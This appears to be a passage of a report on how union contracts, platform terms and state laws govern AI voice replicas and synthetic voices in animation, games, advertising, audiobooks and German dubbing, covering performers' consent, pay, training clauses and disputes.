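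In the 2023 film and television contract, a performer's rights over a replica depended on whether people could recognise the performer in it. That test works for a film star's face, but it would exclude an actor who plays a cartoon squirrel in a voice unlike their own.

The 2023 animation agreements therefore replaced it, as SAG-AFTRA (2024) explained to members before they voted. If an actor takes part in making the replica for a production, contracts or other business records need only show whose voice the producer used. If the producer obtains or makes the replica independently, it need only sound like the character. The squirrel's actor has a right to refuse in both cases, even if no viewer could name them.

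The first test relies on the studio's own paperwork, which an actor may never see. The union can demand meetings with producers twice a year, and the meetings must cover systems for tracking replicas.

The animation terms also apply when a producer, instead of recording an actor, types the actor's name into a voice generator and asks for something similar. The film contract required consent for this only if the prompt also mentioned a major facial feature, which would make no sense for a voice. In animation, the name alone is enough to require consent, and SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) confirms that the producer needs it from every performer named in the prompt. A producer could presumably avoid this rule by describing the voice without naming anyone, although the character test might still apply if the result sounded like an existing role.

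The agreements also removed a condition that limited the film rules on synthetic performers to human roles. A studio that wants a stock synthetic voice for a talking dog has to notify the union and bargain over it, but doesn't need any individual's consent.

SAG-AFTRA members approved new TV animation contracts on October 29, 2026, with about 95 percent in favour. The contracts run until June 2030 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The television agreement keeps the animation provisions and adds the AI improvements from the 2026 film and television contract (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). One of those improvements requires producers to get consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language, for productions that start from July 2027 (Association of Talent Agents, 2026, *ATA Excerpted Summary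 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*). Under the 2023 terms, producers could do this without consent.

### Video games

SAG-AFTRA began a strike against video game companies on July 26, 2024. AI was reportedly the main obstacle to a deal, and more than 95 percent of voting members approved the new agreement a year later, according to PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement*.

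The agreement requires consent in either a separate document or a specifically signed rider, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains. The description must tell the actor whether the replica will have to use profanity or racial slurs, and whether the game will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does. When speech is generated in real time, the actor cannot review everything the character might say before agreeing, as they could with a script.

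For most uses, an employer cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the actor. It must ask later, when the actor can refuse without losing the original job. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must also report which characters used a replica, so the actor can check the report against the consent form.

The game agreement may protect disguised voices less well than the animation agreements do. A replica must be "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer, and Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that the phrase has no clear definition. On the law firm's reading, an AI performance that nobody could identify appears to be exempt, even if the company made it from an actor's work. This gap could matter because games have many characters, such as goblins and aliens, whose voices are disguised.

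Companies also need an actor's consent to prompt a voice generator with the actor's name, or to make a replica from outside material such as a podcast interview. These rules cover only performers who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA agreement in the past three years. Companies don't need consent for satire and other uses that the First Amendment protects, or for some pre-production material that the public will never hear. A company also doesn't have to ask the actor again if it gets the replica from a platform that the actor has authorised.

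Actors can suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike. Without this right, a company could keep producing dialogue with the strikers' voices.

### Advertisements

Narrativ is an online platform where performers license replicas of their voices for audio advertisements. Its agreement with SAG-AFTRA, announced in August 2024, has the strictest consent rules of the four. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), an advertiser must identify the product and supply the script, and the advertisement cannot run until the performer accepts. Performers can also rule out whole categories of advertisement, such as gambling, when they sign up, so they don't have to decline each offer.

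When a performer ends the licence, SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* requires Narrativ to delete the replica and "all pre-existing material" used to create it. According to the union's FAQ, Narrativ also may not use the recordings or the replica to train "a foundational model". The addendum was due to expire on March 31, 2025, after which the parties were to discuss a renewal. It is unclear whether they agreed on one.

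Few companies let performers withdraw so completely. Ethovox, a voice company led by Cissy Jones, lets performers leave with 30 days' notice, but customers who already hold a licence that the performer approved can keep using the voice. This protects customers who have built products around the voice but disadvantages performers who change their minds.

Fixed time limits are more common in advertising, where producers are used to buying a voice for a set period. The Joint Policy Committee's *2025 2028 AI Dynamic Audio Waiver Year Two* (2026), which covers software-customised audio advertisements, offers use periods from four weeks to one year. These periods limit how long the advertisement can run, so a producer could keep the replica longer unless another term required its deletion. A waiver for audio advertising described by SAG-AFTRA requires deletion of the replica when the employment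 relationship ends.

The rules on separate approval are less strict for ordinary commercials. Under the 2025 contracts, producers can obtain consent for advertisements they have not yet hired the performer to make, as long as the description is reasonably specific, according to DLA Piper (2025).

| Element | Sound recordings | TV animation | Video games | Narrativ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signature | Yes | Yes, or a conspicuous clause with its own signature | Yes, or a signed rider | Performer accepts each offer |
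| Specific description | Yes | Yes | Yes, including real-time speech | Product and script |
| Approval for each project | Yes, but an album is one project | Yes, but one consent can list several episodes | For most uses | Every advertisement |
| Time limit | None | None listed | None listed | Until the performer leaves |
| Deletion | None | None listed | None listed | Replica and recordings |
| Separate permission for training | None | None; from 2026, notice to the union of some training licences | None listed | Training a foundational model banned |

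### How specific is "reasonably specific"?

Most of these agreements depend on the phrase "reasonably specific description of the intended use". Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* counted it five times in the union's summary of the 2023 film and television deal and found it vague. The worry is that "reasonably" lets a producer write something like "for purposes connected with the series".

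The union disagrees. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* predicts that an arbitrator would require a specific description. For example, a producer who wants one consent to cover several episodes of a series would have to identify each episode, describe how it will use the replica in each, and ask again if the plan changes. That would rule out the catch-all wording, but this is the union's interpretation, and an arbitrator could be more lenient.

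### The Findaway clause

None of this helps a performer when someone else gives the permission. The audiobook company Findaway Voices had a clause in its distribution agreement, which rights holders accepted, that let Apple train on its recordings. The clause had been there for years before narrators and authors noticed it in early 2023, according to Writer Beware's *Outrage Over New Terms of Use at Findaway Voices Forces Change*. It covered "machine learning" and appeared among terms about distribution. Rights holders could opt out, but a narrator who didn't control the rights could only ask the author or publisher to do so.

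Apple and Findaway promised to stop the training, but Findaway never removed the clause. Spotify, which had bought Findaway, replaced the whole agreement in February 2024. The first draft of the new agreement was broader and would have given Spotify an irrevocable licence to make "derivative works" from the recordings, which could have included copies of a narrator's voice.

Spotify rewrote the licence a day later, after many authors and narrators protested. The revised terms do not let Spotify use recordings to create "a new, machine-generated voice without your permission". But "your" refers to the person who accepts the terms, usually the rights holder, so a narrator hired for a fee still has no say unless their contract with the author or publisher gives them one. Writer Beware also wonders whether the word "new" allows Spotify to duplicate an existing voice.

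AudioBee, an audiobook production company, sensibly bars everyone who handles a narrator's recordings from using them for AI. Its contracts with narrators bind the company and its engineers, and its contracts with authors bind the authors.

SAG-AFTRA has audiobook contracts too, but it is unclear what protection, if any, they give against replicas or training. Narrators in Audible's replica programme approve each project, but only because of the programme's terms, which a company can usually change more easily than a union contract.

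Outside union contracts, performers often have to rely on voluntary promises. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) asks companies to sign a pledge covering training, consent, control, compensation, security and sourcing. NAVA's *fAIr Voices* principles forbid companies to train synthetic voices on a person's recordings without authorisation and require that performers have "reasonable control" over what a replica produces. Several of the companies listed, including LA Casting, don't make or use synthetic voices at all, so the pledge has little effect on what they do. The association also has no arbitration system comparable to a union's.

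The union contracts are weakest on AI training. SAG-AFTRA told members that it could not win an outright ban on training in the 2023 film negotiations, partly because courts were still considering whether training requires permission. Under the 2026 film terms, when a producer sells an outside company a licence to train a publicly available AI system on performances, it must notify the union and discuss the matter if the union asks. The performer still has no veto, and the clause doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model. German dubbing actors have also been fighting over training clauses.

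### Old signatures

Many performers signed broad contracts before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. Some film contracts, for example, allowed producers to use an actor's "simulated likeness and voice". A producer might now read those words as permission for a replica.

SAG-AFTRA considers such clauses void because it believes employers must negotiate the use of replicas with the union. But the union concedes in its FAQ that no arbitrator has ruled on the question. It relies instead on the 2023 contract, which applies to any later use of a replica, even one a producer made earlier.

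The music agreement, by contrast, lets record companies rely on consent that a royalty artist gave before the agreement was ratified, even if that consent covered everything and was not in a separate document. During the video game strike, SAG-AFTRA (2025) proposed protecting performers against new replicas "regardless of when the underlying performances were rendered", and described this as standard in its other agreements. The music agreement does cover new replicas made from old recordings, but this gives little protection to a singer whose old contract already counts as consent.

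### California and New York

Two state laws have limited vague replica clauses since January 2025. California's AB 2602 makes a clause unenforceable if it meets all of these conditions:

- It allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated clearly stated replica terms, nor a union whose contract expressly covers replicas.

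New York's digital replica contract law uses much the same test. Both laws apply to new performances recorded from 2025 on, so they can override a clause signed in 2015.

Suppose a narrator without a lawyer or union contract agrees that a publisher "may simulate Narrator's voice in any media". If the publisher uses a replica for the book's sequel, the narrator can argue that the clause doesn't allow this. The rest of the contract remains valid, including the publisher's right to sell the original recording. If the clause had named the sequel and described how the publisher would use the replica, it would probably be enforceable, even if the narrator received nothing extra.

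AB 2602 makes broad AI permissions hidden in standard terms unenforceable, but it sets no fine for writing them. A publisher can therefore leave such a clause in the contract and hope that the narrator never learns it is unenforceable. Respeecher (2026), a company that sells AI voices, overstates the law by describing it as making it "illegal" to hide these permissions.

The laws also leave out most of the six elements. They don't require a time limit, deletion or new approval for each project. They don't cover training a general model whose voices don't resemble any particular person. They probably wouldn't have helped in the Findaway case, because the narrators objected to training, and the clause was in an agreement about distributing recordings, not a contract for a narrator's services.

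These laws may protect union members less than they protect freelancers, because a union contract that addresses replicas can exclude a performer from their coverage. A singer's vague consent from 2015 could then remain valid, because the music agreement preserves it and the statute may not apply.

### Michael Caine and Barbara Cartland

Michael Caine, who consulted on the *Odyssey* audiobook, had far more control than most performers over the replica that read it. A famous actor can also afford to refuse such an offer, and the company can't replace him with a cheaper performer because it wants his particular voice.

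Caine was 93 when the audiobook came out, and a voice replica can still be used after the performer dies. Under the union's music agreement, an artist's consent continues after death unless the artist limited it. Anyone who licenses their voice in old age therefore has reason to decide whether the permission ends when they die and, if it doesn't, who may approve new scripts.

Barbara Cartland, the British romance novelist, died in 2000, so she could not consent to or refuse an AI audiobook. She is among the subjects of Millicent Weber's Scroll.in article on the cloning of romance authors. When someone dies without leaving instructions, only their estate can approve a replica. The estate may know what the person would have wanted, but it also benefits from the sales.

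English law has traditionally recognised no general right in a person's voice, so an estate may have less legal control over a voice than its approval of a replica suggests. Cartland's heirs have more practical power through the copyright in her novels, which lasts until the end of 2070. Until then, nobody can lawfully publish an audiobook of them without the copyright holder's permission. An estate that controlled only a dead narrator's voice would be in a weaker position.

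SAG-AFTRA's contracts give dead performers some protection where the law gives little. A producer needs permission from the performer's authorised representative. If a record company cannot find one, it can ask the union to consent on the artist's behalf, and the union's decision stands even if a representative comes forward later. After the 2023 film deal, the union said it expected to set up a system for members to leave instructions. Without them, union officials would have to guess whether a singer would have liked the song.

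### When refusing costs the job

SAG-AFTRA's FAQ on the 2023 film contract says a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica ("The short answer is yes"). This is the most serious objection to relying on consent, because an unknown actor with bills to pay may sign whatever the producer puts in front of them. Putting a specific description on a separate page documents that pressure better but doesn't reduce it.

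The union replies that producers were already making scans a condition of work, and that some surprised actors with the demand on set. Performers now get at least 48 hours' notice, or notice when they are hired if that is later, so they can get advice, ask for more money or turn down the part before they have arranged their lives around it. This is a real improvement for performers with other offers but does little for those without any.

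An actor's bargaining power depends partly on when the producer asks for consent. An actor who must agree to every future use before getting a first job has almost none. If the producer has to ask again for each project, the actor can accept the first job and refuse the sequel. The producer of a game would then have to recast the part or pay the actor to record it, and players may complain if a familiar character's voice changes. A narrator whose voice listeners wouldn't miss has less bargaining power, because the publisher can switch to a stock voice without the narrator's consent.

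Consent rules are much better at preventing secret copying than at protecting jobs. The union could ask for a ban on requiring performers to consent to a replica as a condition of hiring, but the ban would be hard to enforce because producers rarely have to explain why they cast someone else. A high minimum price for using a replica would be easier to check and would give producers less reason to insist on one.

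## What are performers paid when a machine speaks in their place?

When a producer uses a performer's replica, the performer may earn a studio fee, a multiple of that fee, a share of royalties or a payment for the recordings that trained a model. The amount varies greatly between industries. Under union terms, an American radio announcer can earn more from a replica than from a studio session, while a narrator on Audible's standard royalty terms earns half as much per sale. If a producer uses a stock voice, it isn't obvious whom to pay.

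### One and a half session fees

Since April 2025, the union contract with advertisers for American audio commercials has set minimum pay for the use of replicas (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). A producer who uses a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person pays 1.5 session fees for each commercial. The producer also pays the same use fees as if the performer had recorded the commercial, based on where it runs and for how long. Time the performer spends helping to make the replica counts as paid work.

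The use fee for an advertisement that runs for a year on websites, social media and streaming audio services is $1,529 before the contract's annual increases. With a session fee of $400, a round figure for illustration, an announcer who records in the studio earns $1,929, and one whose replica is used instead earns $2,129, about 10 percent more. The producer also pays health and retirement contributions in both cases.

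The use fee does the most to stop replicas from undercutting human announcers, because it is much larger than the extra half session fee. An advertiser may still prefer the replica, since nobody has to book a studio and the announcer doesn't have to be available.

A producer owes no extra payment if the performer negotiated a higher fee that already includes the replica's work, or if the performer could have done that work during a session the producer had paid for. A producer might use the second exception to argue that a session had time left for another advertisement.

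The same formula applies to on-camera commercials, according to DLA Piper's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025). Stacy Marcus of the law firm led the negotiations for the advertisers.

The 2026 film and television contract sets a minimum payment for a replica that a producer gets from elsewhere, such as one an actor made with a voice company. The producer must pay at least the union's rate for a day's acting, plus residuals (payments for reruns and other reuse) if a human performance would have earned them. Previously the two sides could agree on any price, as the Association of Talent Agents explains. The minimum is apparently the same for one line as for a whole film, so an actor whose replica has a large part will have to negotiate for more.

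### Payment for training

It is hard to say how much any one speaker contributed to a general voice model's output. Cissy Jones's company Ethovox pays performers session fees for their recordings and then a share of revenue for the life of the model. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox*, the model won't reproduce any performer's voice recognisably, so these payments don't depend on whether listeners can identify the performer.

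TheWrap does not give the percentage, and each performer's share could be very small. For example, if Ethovox set aside $100,000 a year for 500 performers, each would receive $200. The payments might also stop when a newer model replaced this one, unless the company had agreed to keep paying performers whose recordings it reused.

SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement in January 2024 with Replica Studios, a company that licensed replicas of performers' voices to video game developers. When a developer licenses an individual voice, the company knows whose voice it is and can pay that performer directly. Some SAG-AFTRA members objected to the union's deals with AI companies because they see any use of AI as a threat to their livelihoods. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, replied that voice actors need "more contractual protection, not less".

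Few agreements put a price on AI training. The audio commercials contract forbids producers from training generative AI on performances without the union's consent, but doesn't set a price for that consent. In film and television, the union can request talks about training licences. Those talks cover "remuneration, if any", so performers aren't guaranteed a share.

ACX tells narrators who build replicas for Audible that it may use their recordings "in continuing to develop the technology", but its description of how narrators get paid includes no payment for this use. A narrator who builds a replica and never gets a job with it may therefore have given Audible two and a half hours of training material for free.

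### Ten dollars from an audiobook

Narrators in Audible's replica programme could at first earn only a share of royalties. Since July 2025, according to ACX, they have also been able to charge a rate per finished hour, or take a smaller fee plus a share of royalties. The narrator and the rights holder negotiate the rate.

Audible's new royalty terms took effect on May 26, 2026, and the old ones expire at the end of the year, according to ACX's *How royalties work*. Kindle Direct Publishing's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Audiobooks with Virtual Voice* (2026) sets separate rules for Amazon's stock voices. The table shows how $10 of net receipts, the money left after taxes, discounts and returns, is divided under each set of terms. It assumes that books made through ACX are exclusive to Audible, Amazon and Apple.

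| Who or what reads the book | Rights holder | Narrator | Amazon and Audible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Voice | $4.00 | Nothing | $6.00 |
| Voice replica, old terms | $3.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Voice replica, new terms | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| Human on royalty share, old terms | $2.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Human on royalty share, new terms | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Human paid a fee, new terms | $5.00 | Fee only | $5.00 |

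Under the new terms, an author who uses Virtual Voice instead of a replica of a narrator's voice earns only 25 cents more per sale, while Amazon keeps an extra dollar. An author who pays a human narrator up front earns the most per sale but risks losing money. If a ten-hour novel costs $4,000 to record and edit and the author earns $5 per sale, it takes 800 sales to cover the cost. It would take 4,000 for the author to do better than with Virtual Voice, if both versions sold equally well.

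Authors on royalty share have more reason to replace a narrator's human reading with the narrator's replica, because the author's share rises from $2.50 to $3.75 and the narrator's falls from $2.50 to $1.25. A human reading would have to sell 50 percent more copies to earn the author as much. ACX lets rights holders compare the two by requesting live and replica auditions for the same book.

These figures are less reliable for sales to Audible members, who often pay with a monthly credit. Under the new ACX terms, Audible divides the revenue from each member's plan among the titles the member engaged with, in proportion to their cash prices. Virtual Voice uses an older formula, which reduces a book's cash price by a factor based on all membership sales. A Virtual Voice book must have a list price between $3.99 and $14.99, so many will bring in less than $10 per sale.

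### What an hour of the narrator's time earns

A narrator may reasonably accept half the royalty for much less than half the work. ACX says most producers need five to seven hours to make one finished hour of audio, so a ten-hour novel takes about 60 hours. With a replica, the narrator doesn't read the book aloud but still corrects pronunciation, pacing and pauses. ACX doesn't estimate how long these corrections take.

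The comparison below assumes that the replica requires two hours of work per finished hour, one for listening and one for corrections. It also assumes that each version sells 1,000 copies with net receipts of $10 per copy, and that the new terms apply.

| | Human on royalty share | Voice replica on royalty share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator's time | 60 hours | 20 hours |
| Narrator's income | $2,500 | $1,250 |
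| Income per hour | About $42 | About $63 |

The narrator earns 50 percent more per hour with the replica but half as much per book. The hourly advantage disappears if corrections take three hours per finished hour of audio, or if the replica's version sells a third fewer copies. Building the replica takes another two and a half hours, but only once.

A narrator with plenty of offers could finish three replica books in 60 hours and earn $3,750 instead of $2,500. A narrator with only one offer would earn $1,250 and have 40 hours left without work. The programme therefore benefits narrators only if it brings them many more books. Audible says it will, because so much of the world's writing has no audio edition, but every other narrator who joins can also take on more work.

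Royalties are also risky. If the book sells 100 copies, the narrator earns about $4 an hour for the human reading and $6 for the replica. Narration Box, which sells AI narration, puts the union minimum at around $250 per finished hour. At that rate, a 60-hour job pays about $42 an hour, even if nobody buys the book.

During the beta, a narrator who uses a replica could also correct ten hours of audio and then lose the job. The rights holder can cancel up to seven days after receiving the audiobook, and there is no earlier checkpoint. In a live production, the rights holder checks the first 15 minutes before the narrator records the rest.

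### When there is nobody to pay

Because nobody can claim a stock voice as their own, the commercials contracts require a producer who uses a synthetic performer to pay the union's health and retirement plans. Within 30 days of the first broadcast, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees, benefit contributions on that amount and the use fees that a human would have earned. The actor who might have had the job receives nothing directly, but the producer has less to gain by not hiring an actor.

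However, this fixed charge applies only if at least one human also performs in the advertisement. If every performer is synthetic, the producer and the union negotiate a contribution, "if any". This is a serious gap in audio, because a single announcer often reads an entire radio advertisement, and replacing that announcer with a synthetic voice does not trigger the charge.

The audio contract also forbids producers from using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". A producer who does so must pay the benefit plans what a human would have earned. It is unclear whether this payment is added to the ordinary charge. If it isn't, producers pay nothing extra for breaking the rule.

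A synthetic performer that imitates a real one can also cost less than the fixed charge for an anonymous voice. A producer who creates one by putting a real performer's name or recording into a prompt needs that person's consent and must pay them at least one session fee. The section on generative AI requires no other payment, although the performer can refuse or ask for more.

### The "Tilly tax"

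SAG-AFTRA wanted a similar charge in film and television. People called it the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whose arrival caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025. The fee would have made synthetic performers cost as much as real actors, according to *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026), published during the negotiations. Crabtree-Ireland wanted producers to have a financial reason to hire people.

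The studios refused to consider the payment. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that this was because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The objection is odd, because the payment would cost the studios nothing unless they used synthetic performers. They may have wanted to avoid fixing a price before they knew how useful the technology would be.

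The contract both sides accepted instead says that producers do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union, bargain, and show extra value over both a human performer and a digital replica of one. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned.

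The comparison with a replica could make the test very strict for voices. A studio might justify a synthetic stunt performer by saying the scene is too dangerous for a person, but the union would ask why it couldn't use a paid actor's replica. Reading lines aloud is rarely dangerous, and a replica can say anything a stock voice can. A producer might have a better case if the character is a machine, which Crabtree-Ireland gives as a possible justification.

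But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". A producer might argue that a cheap synthetic narrator adds value by leaving more money for the rest of the film. The union would surely disagree, and an arbitrator would have to decide.

Uncertainty may deter some producers, as Crabtree-Ireland argues, but it could also encourage those who expect to win. If a human performer would have cost $20,000, the Tilly tax would have added about that much every time. Under the new test, a producer who sees a 10 percent chance of having to pay $60,000 faces an expected cost of $6,000, plus legal fees. At a 50 percent chance, the expected cost rises to $30,000, plus legal fees. The test could therefore deter producers more or less than the tax would have, depending on how the first arbitrations turn out.

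The union also counts on delay. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is expensive for a producer who has booked actors and a soundstage. The delay matters less for a narrator or a voice on a telephone, which the producer can add during editing.

Union members approved the contract with 91.42 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 19.25 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. It runs until June 30, 2030. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that such contracts usually last three years and that the studios asked for the fourth. If the test proves weak, the union may have to wait until 2030 to replace it with a fixed charge.

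### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025 the video game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players. Software generated his speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had played the character in the *Star Wars* films and died in 2024. Jones had agreed to let a voice company use his archived recordings to recreate his voice, and his family supported the Fortnite project.

On May 19 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Fortnite's maker, Epic Games, had signed the union's contract. The union alleged that the company had replaced union work with AI-generated voices "without providing notice to the union or the opportunity to bargain", according to Newsday. The law firm Proskauer stresses that the dispute was about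 notice and bargaining, not the technology itself.

SAG-AFTRA did not object to Jones's choice. In its statement, the union celebrated the right of members and their estates to control their replicas, but it also spoke up for actors who had done the work of "matching Darth Vader's iconic rhythm and tone" in earlier games. Those actors had no rights in Jones's voice, so nobody needed their consent, and they had a say only through the union's right to bargain. Any payment to Jones's family would not have replaced their income.

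The union reportedly withdrew the charge on July 31, 2025, three weeks after members approved the new video game agreement. The evidence is thin. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* relies on posts on X, including one from a well-known Fortnite leaker, and notes that neither side had confirmed the withdrawal. If the report is right, the board never decided whether Llama should have bargained first, and the case set no precedent for other employers.

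Epic has since made the technology more widely available through Conversations, an experimental feature unveiled in April 2026 that lets people who build their own games inside Fortnite add talking AI characters. According to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, the characters use technology from companies including ElevenLabs. Many of these creators are presumably individuals or small teams without union contracts, so they have no duty to notify SAG-AFTRA or bargain with it.

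### Outside the contracts

Union minimums apply only to companies that have signed a union contract. SAG-AFTRA tries to control the rest of the market by forbidding its members to license their replicas for non-union productions in any field that a union contract covers. A local car dealer with no union contract can still hire a non-member or use a stock voice without owing anything to the benefit plans.

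Audiobook narrators on ACX can get contributions to the union's health and retirement plans if the rights holder pays through an approved paymaster. For a deal that combines a fee with royalties, the fee must be at least $100 per finished hour. But narrators usually work as freelancers and negotiate with one author or small publisher at a time. If a narrator refuses to license a voice replica for a 12.5 percent royalty, the author can ask another narrator.

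Freelancers who agree on a minimum price may be breaking the law. American competition law lets employees bargain together through a union, but it generally treats self-employed people as separate businesses, which are not allowed to fix prices. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take court-appointed cases until their fees rose.

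In 2022, however, a federal appeals court sided with jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in a dispute over pay, holding that independent contractors can qualify for the labour exemption if the dispute concerns payment for their work. Narrators could use this argument for ordinary recordings, but it is harder to apply to replicas because a fee for the voice itself looks more like a licence fee for a product. A fee for correcting a replica's mistakes still looks like pay for work.

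European freelancers have more freedom to bargain collectively. Guidelines the European Commission issued in 2022 allow self-employed people who work alone to do so if their situation is comparable to that of employees. For example, a narrator who gets at least half of their income from one publisher could qualify.

Even a lawful minimum price for replicas could hurt the narrators it was meant to help. An author who thought a replica too expensive could switch to Virtual Voice, keep $4 of every $10 and pay no narrator. The film contract discourages this kind of switch by requiring a synthetic performer to offer more than a replica could. Amazon's terms for Virtual Voice include neither this requirement nor a fee that would go to narrators.

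## How is AI dubbing being contested outside the United States?

A dubbed film normally has two actors for each speaking part, one on screen and one who records the dialogue in the audience's country. In Germany the same local actor often dubs a star for decades, so viewers associate stars such as Bruce Willis and Jason Momoa with a particular German voice. Because software can replace the local actor without copying that actor's voice, rules requiring consent to copy a voice often don't protect the person who loses the work.

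### Which performer loses?

| What the software does | Whose voice the audience hears | Who might be able to refuse | Who may lose work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the translated dialogue in a stock voice | Nobody identifiable | Usually nobody | The local actor |
| Carries the original actor's voice into the new language | The original actor's | The original actor | The local actor |
| Adjusts the mouths on screen to fit a human dub | The dubbing actor's | The screen actor | Nobody directly |

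Suppose a French film star lets a studio use AI to dub their performance into German in their own voice. The star may be paid for this, and German viewers hear a voice closer to the original. The actor in Berlin who would have recorded the part can't block this by withholding consent, because the software isn't imitating them. The American film contract's new consent rule for translated performances protects only the star.

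An agreement for German screen actors, published by their union, the BFFS (2025), allows Netflix to adapt an actor's lip movements and voice to a foreign language without separate consent. The dubbing actors abroad who might lose roles as a result are not parties to the agreement.

Altering actors' mouths on screen to match dubbed dialogue is less of a threat to local actors. Amazon offers the technique worldwide for one of its series, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026). But it can also let the original cast dub themselves. For the 2025 American release of the Swedish film *Watch the Skies*, the Swedish actors recorded their own lines in English and software changed their mouths to match, so the film didn't need an English-speaking dubbing cast.

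### What Netflix and the union signed

The German dispute is mainly about AI training. Netflix and the actors' union BFFS agreed on AI rules for dubbing in 2025. Netflix put them into the standard rights contract that dubbing actors sign with its studios, so actors who don't belong to the union face the same terms.

The signed text in BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025) requires Netflix to get an actor's "separate and express" consent before using a recognisable replica of their voice for a part they were not hired to play. Netflix also needs consent to use a synthetic voice made with an actor's recordings, even if nobody could recognise the actor in it. This second rule goes further than the American agreements on sound recordings and video games, which protect only identifiable performers.

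A later clause has the actor grant Netflix any consents required to use the recordings for working with "powerful AI systems", optimising them and improving their quality. The clause doesn't contain the word "training", mention a fee or let the actor decline, but it keeps the consent rules for replicas and synthetic voices in force.

How much those rules protect actors depends on what it means to make a voice "with" someone's recordings. If training a model on them counts, Netflix would need permission from every actor in the training data before using the model's voices in other roles. If only the sample that the model imitates counts, Netflix could train on thousands of German performances and then generate a stock voice without asking any of those actors again.

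The training clause also matters when AI is used to recreate a foreign star's voice in German. The model has to learn how German actors match emotional dialogue to lip movements, and professional dubbing recordings would be ideal training data.

### The actors refuse

German dubbing actors began refusing Netflix work in early January 2026, according to a post by the actor Vivien Faber cited in heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. The Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), an association of narrators and voice actors, demanded that consent to AI training be voluntary and not a condition of employment. It said Netflix had ignored its offers to negotiate.

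Reuters reported the boycott on February 3. The Independent's *Voice actors boycott Netflix over AI concerns* describes it as a grassroots action, which a VDS spokesperson confirmed. The number of participants was then unknown, according to Anime Corner's *Netflix Warns Dub Voice Actors Against Boycott Over New AI Training Clause*. The VDS later estimated that two-thirds of dubbing actors were refusing to sign, but nobody has independently checked this estimate.

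According to The Express Tribune (2026), Netflix replied in a letter that the concerns rested on a "misunderstanding" of how it intended to use the recordings. That doesn't fully answer the actors, who object to what the contract permits, because Netflix could change its intentions without asking them to sign again. The VDS also said Netflix had threatened to replace German dubbing with subtitles if actors didn't sign.

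TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix* reports that Natascha Geisler was Jennifer Lopez's German voice until she refused to sign the AI clause. By August, the German voice actors of *Stranger Things* were also boycotting Netflix, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schafft KI Synchronsprecher ab?* (2026).

The BFFS, a union with more than 4,300 members, opposed a boycott. The VDS has fewer than 700 members, all professional speakers. In a statement quoted in heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*, the BFFS said that insecure actors were being pressured into a refusal that would make them lose their parts, fees and later bonuses. It argued that boycotts could not stop AI and would do the industry unforeseeable harm. Marcus Off, a German voice of Johnny Depp, said that without the union's contract there would be no AI rules with Netflix.

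Off may well be right, since German law doesn't give actors a veto over voices that nobody can recognise as theirs. But the union is in an awkward position because it negotiated the training clause, and its members can't easily tell whether it is defending a good compromise or its own mistake.

### Two lawyers' opinions

The VDS commissioned an opinion from the law firm Spirit Legal, which advised actors not to sign. According to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*, the firm made three main objections:

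- The training clause doesn't define a clear type of use, so it is invalid under copyright law.
- The general permission undermines the separate consent rules for replicas and digital editing.
- Actors must accept everything or nothing, and nobody can fully remove a voice from a trained system, so their right under data protection law to withdraw consent is worthless in practice.

The contract grants Netflix its rights for at least 50 years without extra pay. Spirit Legal also criticised a clause that sent disputes to confidential arbitration.

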